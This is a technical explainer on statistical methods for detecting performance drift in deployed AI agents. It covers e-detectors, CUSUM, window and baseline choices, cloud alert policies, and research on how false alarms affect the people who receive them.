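A CUSUM with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, while an e-process with a 5% limit has at least a 95% chance of never raising one. This stronger guarantee makes detection slower when an agent works normally for a long time before it gets worse.

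With bets of 0.4 on each session, the gambler loses more than four fifths of their wealth on a typical day when the success rate hasn't changed. After 30 such days, they have less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar left. If the success rate then falls to 80%, the gambler needs about another 30 days to recover the losses and reach $20. Smaller bets reduce the losses but also slow the gains.

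Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every step. In the gambling picture, the gambler gets another dollar before each session and bets the whole sum:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0,

where Lₙ is the multiplier for session n. Over the six sessions in the table, M would be 0.94, 2.60, 3.38, 4.12, 6.86 and 10.53. However late the change comes, a dollar that arrives just before it has lost nothing on the good days.

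The threshold has to be much higher, because the gambler receives a new dollar every session even when nothing has changed. In a fair game, the gambler therefore has n dollars on average after n sessions, and an alarm set at b dollars takes at least b sessions on average. To match the earlier CUSUM's average run length of 931 days at 200 sessions a day, the threshold would be 931 × 200 = 186,200. By a rough calculation, the e-detector would then take about four days to detect a fall to 80%, whether the fall came in the first week or after a year. The daily CUSUM also takes about four days. However, the CUSUM's run length came from tables for normally distributed scores, while the e-detector's minimum average run length holds under the same conditions as the e-process.

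Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that an e-detector also meets the stricter limit on early false alarms described earlier. In this example, the chance of a false alarm in the first 90 days is at most 9.7%. The limit also holds if the team uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring, but it is then calculated from the expected number of sessions instead of a fixed number.

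A team can also keep the lifetime guarantee and shorten the delay in detecting a late change by splitting a single dollar among all possible starting dates, with smaller shares for later dates. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, suggest a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) for date j. With one starting date a day, this would add at most about four days to the example agent's detection delay for a change after a month, and six or seven days for a change after a year. The guarantee may be worth that extra delay if the alarm switches off the agent automatically, but not if it only prompts a routine check.

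### Three detectors on the same streams

Li compared an e-process with two common alternatives for detecting changes in a judge from its scores on a fixed set of human-labeled items. Each simulated stream had 1,200 positions, with an item re-scored at every fifth position, and any change came at position 300. Li ran 60 streams for each condition on two datasets, one of assistant responses and one of summaries.

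The rolling z-test compared recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. Li calibrated a Page–Hinkley detector on 60 separate streams without a change, to limit false alarms to 10%. The e-process had the same 10% limit but needed no calibration streams. Each cell below gives the result for assistant responses first, then the result for summaries.

| Detector | False alarms, no change | Detected: new judge version | Detected: stricter prompt | Detected: large artificial shift |
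|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

The subtle change was the new judge version, which shifted average scores by at most about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Page–Hinkley mostly missed it. The e-process usually detected it, but slowly, with a median delay of about 500 positions for assistant responses and 555 for summaries.

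The z-test's detection rates are misleading. On the assistant responses, it fired on all 60 streams that contained a change, before the change in 16 and after it in 44. It also fired on three quarters of the streams without a change, so an alarm from such a test is hardly any evidence of drift.

The comparison between the other two detectors is less certain. Li was testing Li's own method, and every judge was a Gemini model. Page–Hinkley's sensitivity depends on its allowance, so another setting might have caught the subtle change. The change also came early, before the e-process had lost much of its wealth. The test drew items at random from a fixed set whose average score under the original judge was known exactly, whereas an agent's live success rate has no exact baseline.

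Two false alarms in 60 streams are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 11%, so the proof is better evidence for the e-process's 10% limit, if the proof's conditions hold.

### Correcting for many metrics

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, and it works even if the metrics are related. For a single daily test of the example agent, a one-sided 5% limit puts the alarm threshold 4.1 points below the baseline. Splitting the 5% among 20 similar metrics puts each threshold 7.0 points below. Splitting it among 20 metrics over 30 days puts each threshold 9.4 points below, so a five-point fall would rarely trigger an alarm on any given day.

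The correction delays an e-process's alarm much less. With 20 metrics, the threshold rises from $20 to $400, but the wealth compounds. If it grows sixfold each day after a metric falls to 80%, reaching the higher threshold takes less than two extra days.

Checking more metrics can also reveal faults that an overall average hides. Li's quality monitor runs a separate e-process for each combination of five rating criteria and six topics, 30 in all, with an alarm threshold of 300. When Li simulated a decline in one criterion on one topic, this monitor could detect it at all three sampling rates tested, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

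Bonferroni is strict when many metrics have changed, because each one still has to reach the full threshold alone. A team may be willing to accept a few wrong metrics on a mostly correct list, in which case it can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged metrics that haven't changed. To keep this rate at or below α with e-processes, the team finds the largest number r such that at least r of its K metrics have a wealth of K/(αr) or more, and flags the r highest. With 20 metrics and a 5% limit, a metric needs $400 to be flagged alone, but four can be flagged together if each has at least $100.

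The false discovery rate is harder to use when monitoring is ongoing. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that if nothing has changed, any monitor with a finite average run length has a rate of 100% at its first alarm. The monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and everything it flags will be false, even if the average wait is 10,000 observations.

A proposed measure called "error over patience" divides the error by the expected monitoring time. It uses the largest ratio over every possible time of change and every stopping rule. If that ratio is at most α, a team that monitors for B days on average has an error of at most αB. For example, to limit its error to 5% over 90 days, a team sets α to 0.05/90. With 20 metrics and one new dollar per metric each day, the Bonferroni version has a threshold of 20 × 90/0.05 = 36,000. At the sixfold daily growth above, the total for a metric that falls five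 points would reach this threshold in about six days.

In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations of 100 streams over 400 steps, separate detectors with no correction for the number of streams gave a false alarm in 97% of runs where nothing changed. The corrected versions did so in 3%. The table below gives the average number of steps each approach needed after a shift of half a standard deviation to flag 80% of the changed streams.

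| Approach | 10 streams changed | 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for number of streams | 61 | 68 |
| False-discovery version | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni version | 104 | 112 |

The false-discovery version detects changes faster when more streams change, because their combined evidence lowers the threshold. This would help a team when a provider's model update shifts many metrics at once.

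Another simulation tested an older method that limits the false discovery rate to 5% at any time chosen in advance. When the researchers instead stopped at its first alarm, it gave a false report in 91% of the runs without a change. Methods that only detect whether any stream has changed, without identifying which, can be faster than all of these because they combine evidence from every stream. A team could use one to raise the alarm, then look for the affected metrics.

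### Combining cheap scores with a few costly labels

Human review and strong judges are often too expensive to use on every session. Prediction-powered monitoring scores every session with a cheap judge and a random sample with a more reliable one, then uses the sample to correct the cheap judge's average:

estimate = average cheap score + average of (reliable label − cheap score) in the sample.

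If the cheap judge's estimate is four points too high, the second term is about −4 and cancels the error. The method helps most when the cheap judge usually agrees with the human labels. If people label 40 of the example agent's 200 daily sessions, those labels alone give a standard error of 5.6 points. If the cheap judge agrees with them on 95% of sessions and errs equally often in each direction, the combined estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points. At 90% agreement it is 5.1 points, hardly better than the labels alone. Having people label all 200 sessions would give 2.5 points.

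*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) shows how to build this correction into any method based on e-values, the single-step form of the evidence behind e-processes. Li's quality monitor uses this approach. A call to the cheap judge cost one eighth as much as a call to the strong one, so using the strong judge on 30% of items cost 43% as much as using it on all of them. At that rate, the monitor missed the one-topic decline in 28% of runs. Li also tried raising the sampling rate as evidence accumulated, which cut the cost to between 21% and 28% of full scoring, but detection took longer.

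These monitors can also ignore harmless changes, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with prediction-powered estimates in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their monitor raises an alarm when the average error since monitoring began clearly exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance.

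The Python library glide includes a monitor of this type. Its tutorial, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, demonstrates the monitor on simulated data from a support assistant, with 100 judged conversations a week, 20 of them also labeled by people. The true hallucination rate (the share of conversations with made-up content) was 28%, and the alarm threshold was 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the monitor gave none in 50 weeks. However, this one run is weak evidence of reliability, because the tutorial sets the monitor's confidence level at only 70%, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime.

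In a second simulation, the hallucination rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was already about 55%. Few labels and a cautious bound caused part of the delay. The monitor also averages all weeks since the start, so the early good weeks kept the average down. An e-detector would avoid this averaging problem because it starts collecting evidence afresh at every step. Csillag and colleagues' method can also detect this kind of change.

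## How long should the window be, and what should it be compared with?

An average over every week since the start, like the one in glide's tutorial, is slow to show a decline. A shorter window drops the early weeks sooner, but its average is noisier. For the example agent, with 200 sessions a day, the standard error is about 2.5 points over one day, 0.95 over seven days and 0.48 over twenty-eight.

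A new fall also shows up in the average only gradually. If the true rate drops by D points and the window of w days contains k days since the drop, the average has fallen by only

D × k/w.

After one day at 80%, the 7-day average is down by 0.7 points and the 28-day average by 0.2. Neither shows the full five-point drop until the last good day has left the window.

The table shows how long each average should take to reach an alarm limit three standard errors below 85%. "Not reached" means the average settles above the limit, although it can still fall below by chance on some days.

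| True fall | 1-day window, limit 77.5% | 7-day window, limit 82.1% | 28-day window, limit 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
| 5 | Not reached | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5 | Not reached | Not reached | 16 |

The 28-day window takes twice as long as the 7-day window to detect a fall that both can detect, but it is better at detecting small falls and slow declines. If the agent loses half a point a week, the 28-day average should reach its limit after about 34 days, the 7-day average after about 44, and the daily score only after more than 100.

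Detecting a two-hour outage requires a window much shorter than a day. The agent handles about eight sessions an hour, which is too few to detect a five-point fall but enough to detect a tool that has stopped working. An alarm set at eight failures in the last ten sessions would go off within about an hour of a total failure. If the agent hasn't changed and sessions are independent, the alarm would go off less than once in a year and a half.

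### Short and long windows together

No single length suits every kind of change, so teams that run web services use several. Google's chapter on alarms builds its recommended rule from the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the failure rate that the service's target allows. A burn rate of 1, kept up for 30 days, uses exactly the month's allowed failures. The share of the allowance used during a window is

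burn rate × window length / 30 days.

Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its allowance in one hour or 5% in six hours, which are burn rates of 14.4 and 6. It suggests opening a ticket for the next working day when the service uses 10% in three days, a burn rate of 1. Severe faults therefore trigger a page quickly, and mild faults that last trigger a ticket.

Long windows also keep an alarm on after the fault ends. If the example agent spent two weeks at 80% before a repair, its 28-day average would stay below the limit for another 20 days. Google recommends requiring a second, shorter window to be over the threshold too, and suggests making it one twelfth as long as the first. In its example, a service produces errors for ten minutes. An alarm that uses a one-hour window and a five-minute window stops five minutes after the errors do, while the one-hour average stays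 over the threshold for 60 minutes.

A short window one twelfth the length of the long one is suited to heavy traffic. Its standard error is √12, or about 3.5, times that of the long window, so if the agent gets little traffic, the alarm may switch on and off by chance. A looser limit for the short window reduces this, and is acceptable because the short window is only used to check that the trouble is continuing.

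Google's burn rates don't suit most agents either. The chapter warns that the one-hour page could never fire for a service with a 90% target, because even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the allowance in an hour. For an agent with an 80% target, a total outage is a burn rate of 5, which is too low to trigger either page. The three-day ticket would still work, and would open when success over about 600 sessions fell below 80%, which is 3.4 standard errors below the example agent's normal rate.

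A team can keep the structure and calculate the limits from its own noise. The example agent's team could use the ten-session rule for outages and the three limits in the table for everything else. If nothing changed, those three limits would together produce false alarms on at most one day in 250. They allow only for chance variation in the sessions. To allow for the noise budget's daily total of 3.9 points, each limit would have to be about 1.5 times as far from the baseline.

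### Windows that set their own length

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't require a fixed window length. The window grows while the scores look stable and shrinks when they change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users would not have to guess how fast their data would change.

After new scores arrive, ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ scores and a newer part with n₁. It compares the two averages, and if they differ by more than a margin ε, it drops the oldest data and reports a change. In the strict version,

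ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check, not over the monitor's lifetime. The margin is wide when either part of the window is small, so one bad hour can't shorten the window unless the drop in the metric is extreme.

That caution slows detection. If the example agent had 30 normal days and then fell to 80%, the strict formula with δ = 0.05 would need about 25 more days to detect the drop. The version in common software uses the variance of the scores and a less cautious correction for the number of splits, and would need between four and five days. The proof does not fully cover this version, so a team should run it on scores from a stable period and count the false alarms.

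If the agent's score fell by 0.05 points a day, the software version would typically report a change after about 80 days, when the score had dropped four points. It would then discard older data and compare new scores with a window that already included much of the decline. The team therefore has to record the level before each cut, or it will see a series of small changes but not their total.

### Several bad windows in a row

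Many teams try to reduce false alarms by requiring two or three bad readings in a row. If each reading has a 5% chance of falling below the line and the readings are independent, three in a row have a chance of

0.05³ = 0.000125, or about 0.01%.

The readings are independent only if they come from different sessions. 7-day averages taken today and tomorrow share six days of data, so if the first is low, the second probably will be too. The last two figures below are approximate.

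| Three readings in a row below a 5% line | Chance if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| Scores from three separate days | 0.01% |
| 7-day average, read once a day | 1.7% |
| 7-day average, read once an hour | 4% |

Waiting for three hourly readings of a weekly average gives hardly more protection against false alarms than acting on one, because the readings share almost all their data. The Agent Stability Index's three-window rule has the same weakness if its 50-interaction window moves one interaction at a time, since the first and third windows then share 48 interactions.

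Requiring three separate days in a row below the 5% line gives strong protection against false alarms, but it delays detection. For the example agent, that line is at about 80.9%. If the true rate falls to 80%, about 60% of days are below the line, and each day above it restarts the count, so three in a row take nine days on average. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms would take about five and a half days, because it also uses how low each score was and doesn't discard the evidence after one better day.

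Google's chapter advises against such rules for service targets. In its example, an alarm requires ten minutes of continuous trouble, so a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers it, even though each outage uses almost 12% of the month's allowed failures.

### Google Cloud's sample policy for agents

Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* gives a sample policy for agents that uses this kind of rule. According to the accompanying text, the alert fires if the average Task Success score falls below 80% over a 30-minute window. The settings are a threshold of 0.8, an average taken over each 60 seconds, and a duration of 1,800 seconds.

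With those settings, the sample policy requires 30 one-minute averages in a row to be below 0.8, rather than a single 30-minute average. Google Cloud's *Behavior of metric-based alerting policies* explains that a threshold condition with a duration is met only when every averaged value in that period violates the threshold. One value that doesn't violate it resets the timer.

Consider a busy agent with five pass-or-fail sessions a minute whose success rate has dropped to 70%. A minute is below 0.8 only if at most three of its five sessions succeed, since four successes give exactly 0.8. The chance of that is

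1 − 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.47.

The chance that 30 given minutes all qualify is 0.47³⁰, or less than one in a billion. The average wait for an alarm would be about 22,000 years. Even if the agent's success rate fell to 50%, the policy would take almost two days to raise an alarm.

The calculation assumes scores of 0 or 1, but Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* describes some judge scores as the share of a rubric's criteria that a response passes. Such scores can vary less, which would shorten the time to an alarm. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.46, the alarm for the agent at 70% would take about two days, still much longer than 30 minutes.

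Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a scoring job that typically runs every ten minutes, on a sample of traffic that the team can cap. If each job's scores arrive together, half an hour may contain only three averages, each based on up to 50 sessions. At a true rate of 70%, all three would fall below 0.8 about three quarters of the time, and the alert would fire if the empty minutes between them didn't reset the timer. Whether it fires therefore depends on the scores' time stamps and the policy's setting for missing data. A team should test the policy with deliberately low scores before relying on it.

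A team can get the average described in the text by setting the averaging period to 1,800 seconds and the duration to zero. At five sessions a minute, that average covers 150 sessions. An agent at 70% would fall below 80% in more than 99% of half-hours, but an unchanged agent at 85% would also do so in about 4% of them, or nearly twice a day. Lowering the threshold to 76%, about three standard errors below normal, removes most of these false alarms and still catches the fall to 70% in more than 90% of half-hours.

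The example agent has only about four sessions in half an hour, so the window has to be much longer. Google Cloud limits the averaging period for these conditions to 25 hours minus any delay in the data's arrival. A 7-day or 28-day window needs either a query in PromQL (a language for monitoring data) or a calculation outside the alert system.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

To interpret a window's average, the team needs a baseline to compare it with. A frozen baseline is a level measured once and kept, such as the first month's 85%. A rolling baseline is recalculated from recent data, such as the 28 days before the current week.

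The length of the baseline matters less than the choice between the two. Comparing a 7-day window with a 7-day baseline gives a standard error 41% larger than comparing it with an exactly known level. With a 28-day baseline, the increase is only 12%, and a longer baseline helps little more.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends rolling baselines. It advises teams to collect two to four weeks of data for each agent, then update the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS argues that normal behavior shifts as an agent matures, so a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

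That argument is strong for metrics where neither a rise nor a fall is good or bad in itself. If a team gives its agent a better search tool, the agent will use the old one less, and an alarm that compares tool use with last spring's figures will go off every day without helping the team. An alarm that is always on also can't signal anything new. The argument is weaker for the success rate. If every day for a month is below the level the team accepted at launch, the alarm may be right.

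A rolling baseline can hide a slow decline altogether. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points a day, and the team compares the last seven days with the 28 days before them. The midpoints of the two periods are 17.5 days apart, so the expected gap is

0.05 × 17.5 ≈ 0.9 points.

The gap between the 7-day average and a moving baseline doesn't grow during a steady decline, because both fall at the same speed. After 200 days the agent has lost 10 points, but the gap is still less than one point, with a standard error of about 1.1. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off on about 1.5% of checks, and an engineer comparing the two averages would see little reason for concern. With the baseline fixed at 85%, the 7-day average should reach the alarm limit after about two months, when the agent has lost three points.

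AWS presents anomaly detection as a way to catch gradual shifts, and its first example is a slowly rising escalation rate. But its CloudWatch service trains the expected range on up to two weeks of data, and according to a post on the AWS operations blog, the range adapts to a slow, long-term trend without anyone adjusting the alarm by hand. That saves work when traffic is growing, but if the escalation rate rises slowly, the expected range would rise with it and hide the increase.

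Rolling baselines also include data from past faults. Three days at 50% can lower a 28-day baseline by almost four points and hide a new fall of that size for weeks. The team should exclude known incidents from the calculation.

Some drift detectors compare recent scores with the best level so far, so the baseline never falls. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes one called FHDDM, which compares the error rate in a sliding window with the lowest rate it has recorded. But the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Among 30 daily scores from the unchanged example agent, the best will be around 90%, which makes an ordinary day look like a five-point fall. Such a detector needs a margin wide enough to allow for this.

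The better remedy is to keep both baselines and use them for different purposes. The rolling comparison detects recent changes, so when it raises an alarm, someone should look at what happened this week. The frozen comparison shows the total loss since the team last accepted the agent's performance. If only the frozen comparison raises an alarm, the likely cause is a slow decline or an old drop that nobody fixed.

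The frozen baseline will sometimes need replacing, for instance after a planned change in the agent's tasks. Somebody should read sessions before deciding to replace it, and should record the old level, the new level and the reason. Four resets of two points each in the same direction add up to an eight-point shift, which is easy to miss if the dashboard shows only the latest baseline.

A team with no trustworthy launch figure can compare the last 28 days with the 28 days that ended 90 days earlier. If the metric falls by 0.05 points a day, the two averages differ by 4.5 points, nearly seven standard errors. This baseline also rolls forward, but it is far enough behind to show the decline. The team needs about four months of data before it can start.

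### Whole weeks

If the agent gets harder requests on Mondays, a 3-day average will tend to drop when the window includes a Monday. With a true rate of 80% on Mondays and 85% on other days, the average would move by 1.7 points as each Monday entered and left, slightly more than its standard error. A 7-day window always contains one Monday, so the weekly cycle doesn't move its average. Windows of 14 and 28 days also contain a fixed number of Mondays, but a calendar month can have four or five.

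Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over one or more full weeks, because a week was the longest cycle in their GPT-4o scores. They also advise spacing the measurements evenly, at least daily and ideally hourly. With a weekly cycle, a probe suite run every Tuesday morning may score consistently high or low. This does no harm while the schedule stays the same, but if someone moves the run to Friday night, the score may appear to change.

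For a 1-day window, the team can compare each Monday with the previous four Mondays. The standard error of the difference is then 2.8 points, slightly more than the 2.5 points it would be if the usual Monday level were known exactly. AWS says CloudWatch can learn hourly, daily and weekly patterns, but two weeks of training data contain each weekday only twice. With two Mondays as the baseline, the example agent's standard error rises to 3.1 points, and one unusual Monday would make up half the baseline.

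### Agents with few sessions

Windows measured in hours work badly when traffic is light or uneven. If an agent handles 40 sessions on a weekday and five on a Sunday, the standard error of its daily score is 5.6 points on the weekday and 16 on the Sunday. One failure on Sunday brings the score to 80%, and two bring it to 60%.

Google's chapter describes the extreme case of a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% success target. A single failed request gives an hourly failure rate of 10%, which is a burn rate of 100, and immediately triggers a page to an engineer.

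A window counted in sessions avoids this. The average of the last 200 sessions has a standard error of 2.5 points whether those sessions took one day or ten, so one threshold works throughout the year. But the delay then depends on traffic. An agent with 20 sessions a day needs ten days to fill the window. If most of its users go away for August, a score in September may still include sessions from July.

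The team can also remove weekly cycles by using the smallest whole number of weeks that contains at least 200 sessions. For an agent with 20 sessions a day, that is two weeks.

Windows counted in sessions also don't reveal when data stops arriving. If the agent stops completing sessions, or the scoring job breaks, there are no new scores and the average stays the same. The team needs a separate alarm that fires after a set number of hours without new scores. Google Cloud offers one, called a metric-absence condition.

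Small groups of requests can reveal only large changes quickly. With ten refund requests a day, a test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate needs about 43 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the metric from 85% to 80%. Detecting a fall to 65% takes three days.

If an agent handles only a few sessions a day and each one matters, as with contracts or insurance approvals, the team may do better without an alarm threshold. Google's chapter suggests that a business may want to investigate every failure of a valuable request that nobody retries. At five sessions a day and an 85% success rate, the team would read about five failed sessions a week.

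## What do false alarms do to the people who receive them?

People tend to respond worse to alarms when most earlier ones were false. They may take longer to check, check only some alarms, or switch the alarm off. In hospitals, where bedside monitors often sound when nobody needs help, this is called alarm fatigue. The research closest to an agent team's situation comes from security operations centers, where analysts sort alerts about possible intruders.

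### Why most alarms can be false

A rule that rarely misfires can still be wrong most times it goes off. Suppose an agent has really drifted on one day in 100, and a rule catches 80% of those days but also misfires on 5% of normal days. In 10,000 days, it goes off on 80 of the 100 days with drift and on 495 of the 9,900 normal days. Only 80 of its 575 alarms are right, or 14%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

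P(drift | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.8)/(0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge the rule by its 5% misfire rate and forget how rare drift is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows how severe the problem is in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to misfire on no more than about one normal record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

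For an agent that drifts on one day in 100, the figures are less extreme:

| Drift days caught | Normal days with a false alarm | Alarms a year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 21 | 14% |
| 100% | 5% | 22 | 17% |
| 80% | 1% | 6.5 | 45% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4.7 | 62% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 89% |

Catching every drift day hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting misfires to 0.5% raises it to 62%. With the same data, though, a team can cut misfires only by missing more drift. If the example agent's true success rate dropped to 80% on one day in 100, about 17% of the five-point rule's alarms would be correct. With the alarm threshold at 78%, about a third would be correct, but the team would miss three quarters of the bad days.

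Under the first rule in the table, a day without an alarm is only slightly more likely to be normal than an average day (99.8% versus 99%).

These calculations treat each day separately, which suits short episodes. For drift that lasts until somebody fixes it, a team can compare the number of real changes per year with the number of false alarms. The earlier CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 931 days, or about 0.4 times a year. If the agent drifts twice a year and the CUSUM catches both changes, about 84% of its alarms are right. If the team runs 20 such detectors on different metrics, and each drift affects only one metric, the share of alarms that are right falls to about 20%. Nobody has good figures for how often deployed agents drift, so a team has to guess the base rate at first and correct it from its own records.

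### How people respond to unreliable alarms

When Axelsson wrote, no one had run experiments on how many false alarms people could tolerate in intrusion detection. Axelsson inferred from research in power stations, paper mills and large ships that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.

Laboratory experiments show a more gradual response. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none.

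Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a bad strategy for someone who can't tell the true alarms from the false ones. The first rule in the table catches 80% of drift days, but an engineer who followed up a random 14% of its alarms would investigate only about 11% of drift days. With the rule that is right 62% of the time, an engineer who used matching would investigate about half. Bliss and colleagues didn't test rates as low as 14%, and an engineer who can look at the data should do better than a random choice. Still, the calculation shows how false alarms can cause missed drift even when the detector works.

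In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, played junior analysts reviewing security alerts. Each alert reported that one user had logged in from two cities within a short time, and the volunteers decided whether to escalate it to a senior colleague. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false). The volunteers did not know how reliable the system was and got no feedback.

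The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4 for the other group. A smaller share of the alarms it escalated were true, with a median precision of 0.33 against 0.80. But the two groups caught similar shares of the true alarms, with medians of 0.86 and 0.83. The averages were further apart, at 0.69 and 0.78, but the difference was not statistically significant.

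The base rate can explain nearly all of the drop in precision, so the drop is weak evidence that false alarms damage judgment. The groups' average scores imply that volunteers wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and about 23% in the second. If the first group had judged seven true and 43 false alarms with the same skill, its precision would have been about 0.31. The extra time is better evidence of a change in behavior, although false alarms may take longer to judge than true ones, and the experimenters did not compare the two.

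In some earlier experiments that the paper reviews, people who knew an alarm system was unreliable took longer to respond because they checked its alarms first. When the system gave them too little information to check, they tended to accept every alarm or ignore them all. In Sawyer and Hancock's experiment on phishing emails, people got worse at spotting malicious messages as these became rarer. The 2023 paper suggests that this may happen only when true alarms are very rare, since Sawyer and Hancock saw it when 99% of alarms were false.

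These experiments tested students or volunteers in short sessions, not over months of shift work. They therefore provide stronger evidence that people adjust to unreliable alarms than that people become fatigued by them.

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Most evidence about working analysts is self-reported. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed.

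The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. The figures survey respondents gave for their own work varied widely. One said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

In earlier interviews by other researchers, analysts had not regarded false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues attributed the difference from their own findings partly to the term "false positive". Their interviewees distinguished a false alarm, where no security event had occurred, from a benign trigger, where the rule had correctly detected something that turned out to be legitimate. They attributed most of what they called false positives to benign triggers. For example, one center's tools kept flagging old, vulnerable versions of Java that its customers had chosen to keep. Another alarm, meant to detect attacks on databases, searched for the words "drop table" and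 went off whenever a furniture seller sold a drop table.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reports a measurement from another center that supports the distinction. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from successful attacks, while 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business explanation.

Agent teams will see both kinds of unwanted alarm. If the example agent scores 78% by bad luck, the alarm is false. If its score falls because a customer has started sending harder requests, or because the agent now hands more doubtful cases to people, the alarm is a benign trigger. A larger sample or a better detector reduces false alarms but can increase benign triggers, because it detects smaller real changes, including harmless ones.

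Alahmadi and colleagues also asked what was wrong with the alarms, and derived five properties that a good one should have:

- Reliable: the rule looks for something specific and stable, and the system learns from analysts' corrections.
- Explainable: the analyst can see why the alarm went off.
- Analytical: the tool supports the questions an analyst would ask next, such as whether the activity is still going on.
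- Contextual: the alarm takes account of the organization and its normal routines.
- Transferable: each organization can adapt the rule to its own systems.

In interviews, one incident responder expressed little respect for commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and kept their logic secret, but trusted rules that combined several sources. Analysts at one center investigated a large burst of unfamiliar network traffic, then learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. An agent team would waste time the same way if someone changed the prompt without telling the person on call.

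The study can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and five of the seven centers were in the UK. The findings also depend on what people remembered and chose to report. Some of the extra alerts had little to do with detectors, since analysts who served outside customers passed on doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent if they missed a real one.

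The paper opens with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new tool had detected the attackers' malware, and analysts in Bangalore had passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The paper suggests that the team may have been skeptical of the tool. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that earlier false alarms caused the team's inaction.

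### Newer surveys and a shortage of field evidence

More recent surveys suggest that the complaints persist. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* reports figures from the training organization SANS. In a 2025 survey, more than 60% of respondents encountered false positives frequently or very frequently, and the share answering "very frequently" had risen from 13% to 20% in a year. A 2026 survey of 307 practitioners attributed 66% of false positives to vendor-supplied rules, up from 64% a year earlier. Vectra AI sells detection software, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. The figures measure how often people notice false positives, and none shows that analysts missed more attacks as a result.

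*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 publications and found that most studies tested software on benchmark data and few of the proposed remedies had evidence from working centers. The review proposes three signs of alert fatigue: a high false-positive rate, a high share of alerts left undecided, and a fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The first two can be calculated from ordinary records. For the fall in accuracy, the review cites analysts' own impressions, including those collected by Alahmadi and colleagues.

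Experiments have found that false alarms make people respond more slowly and less often, and surveys have recorded frustration and distrust. Months of false alarms could plausibly make professionals miss real events, but there is much less direct evidence for this.

### Does ranking alerts by risk reduce fatigue?

Security teams often can't remove false alerts at the source, so some try to put the most suspicious ones first. In risk-based alerting, software collects alerts from every tool, scores each one, and notifies an analyst only when the total for one machine or user is high enough. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on the same computer in one day could mean somebody has broken in.

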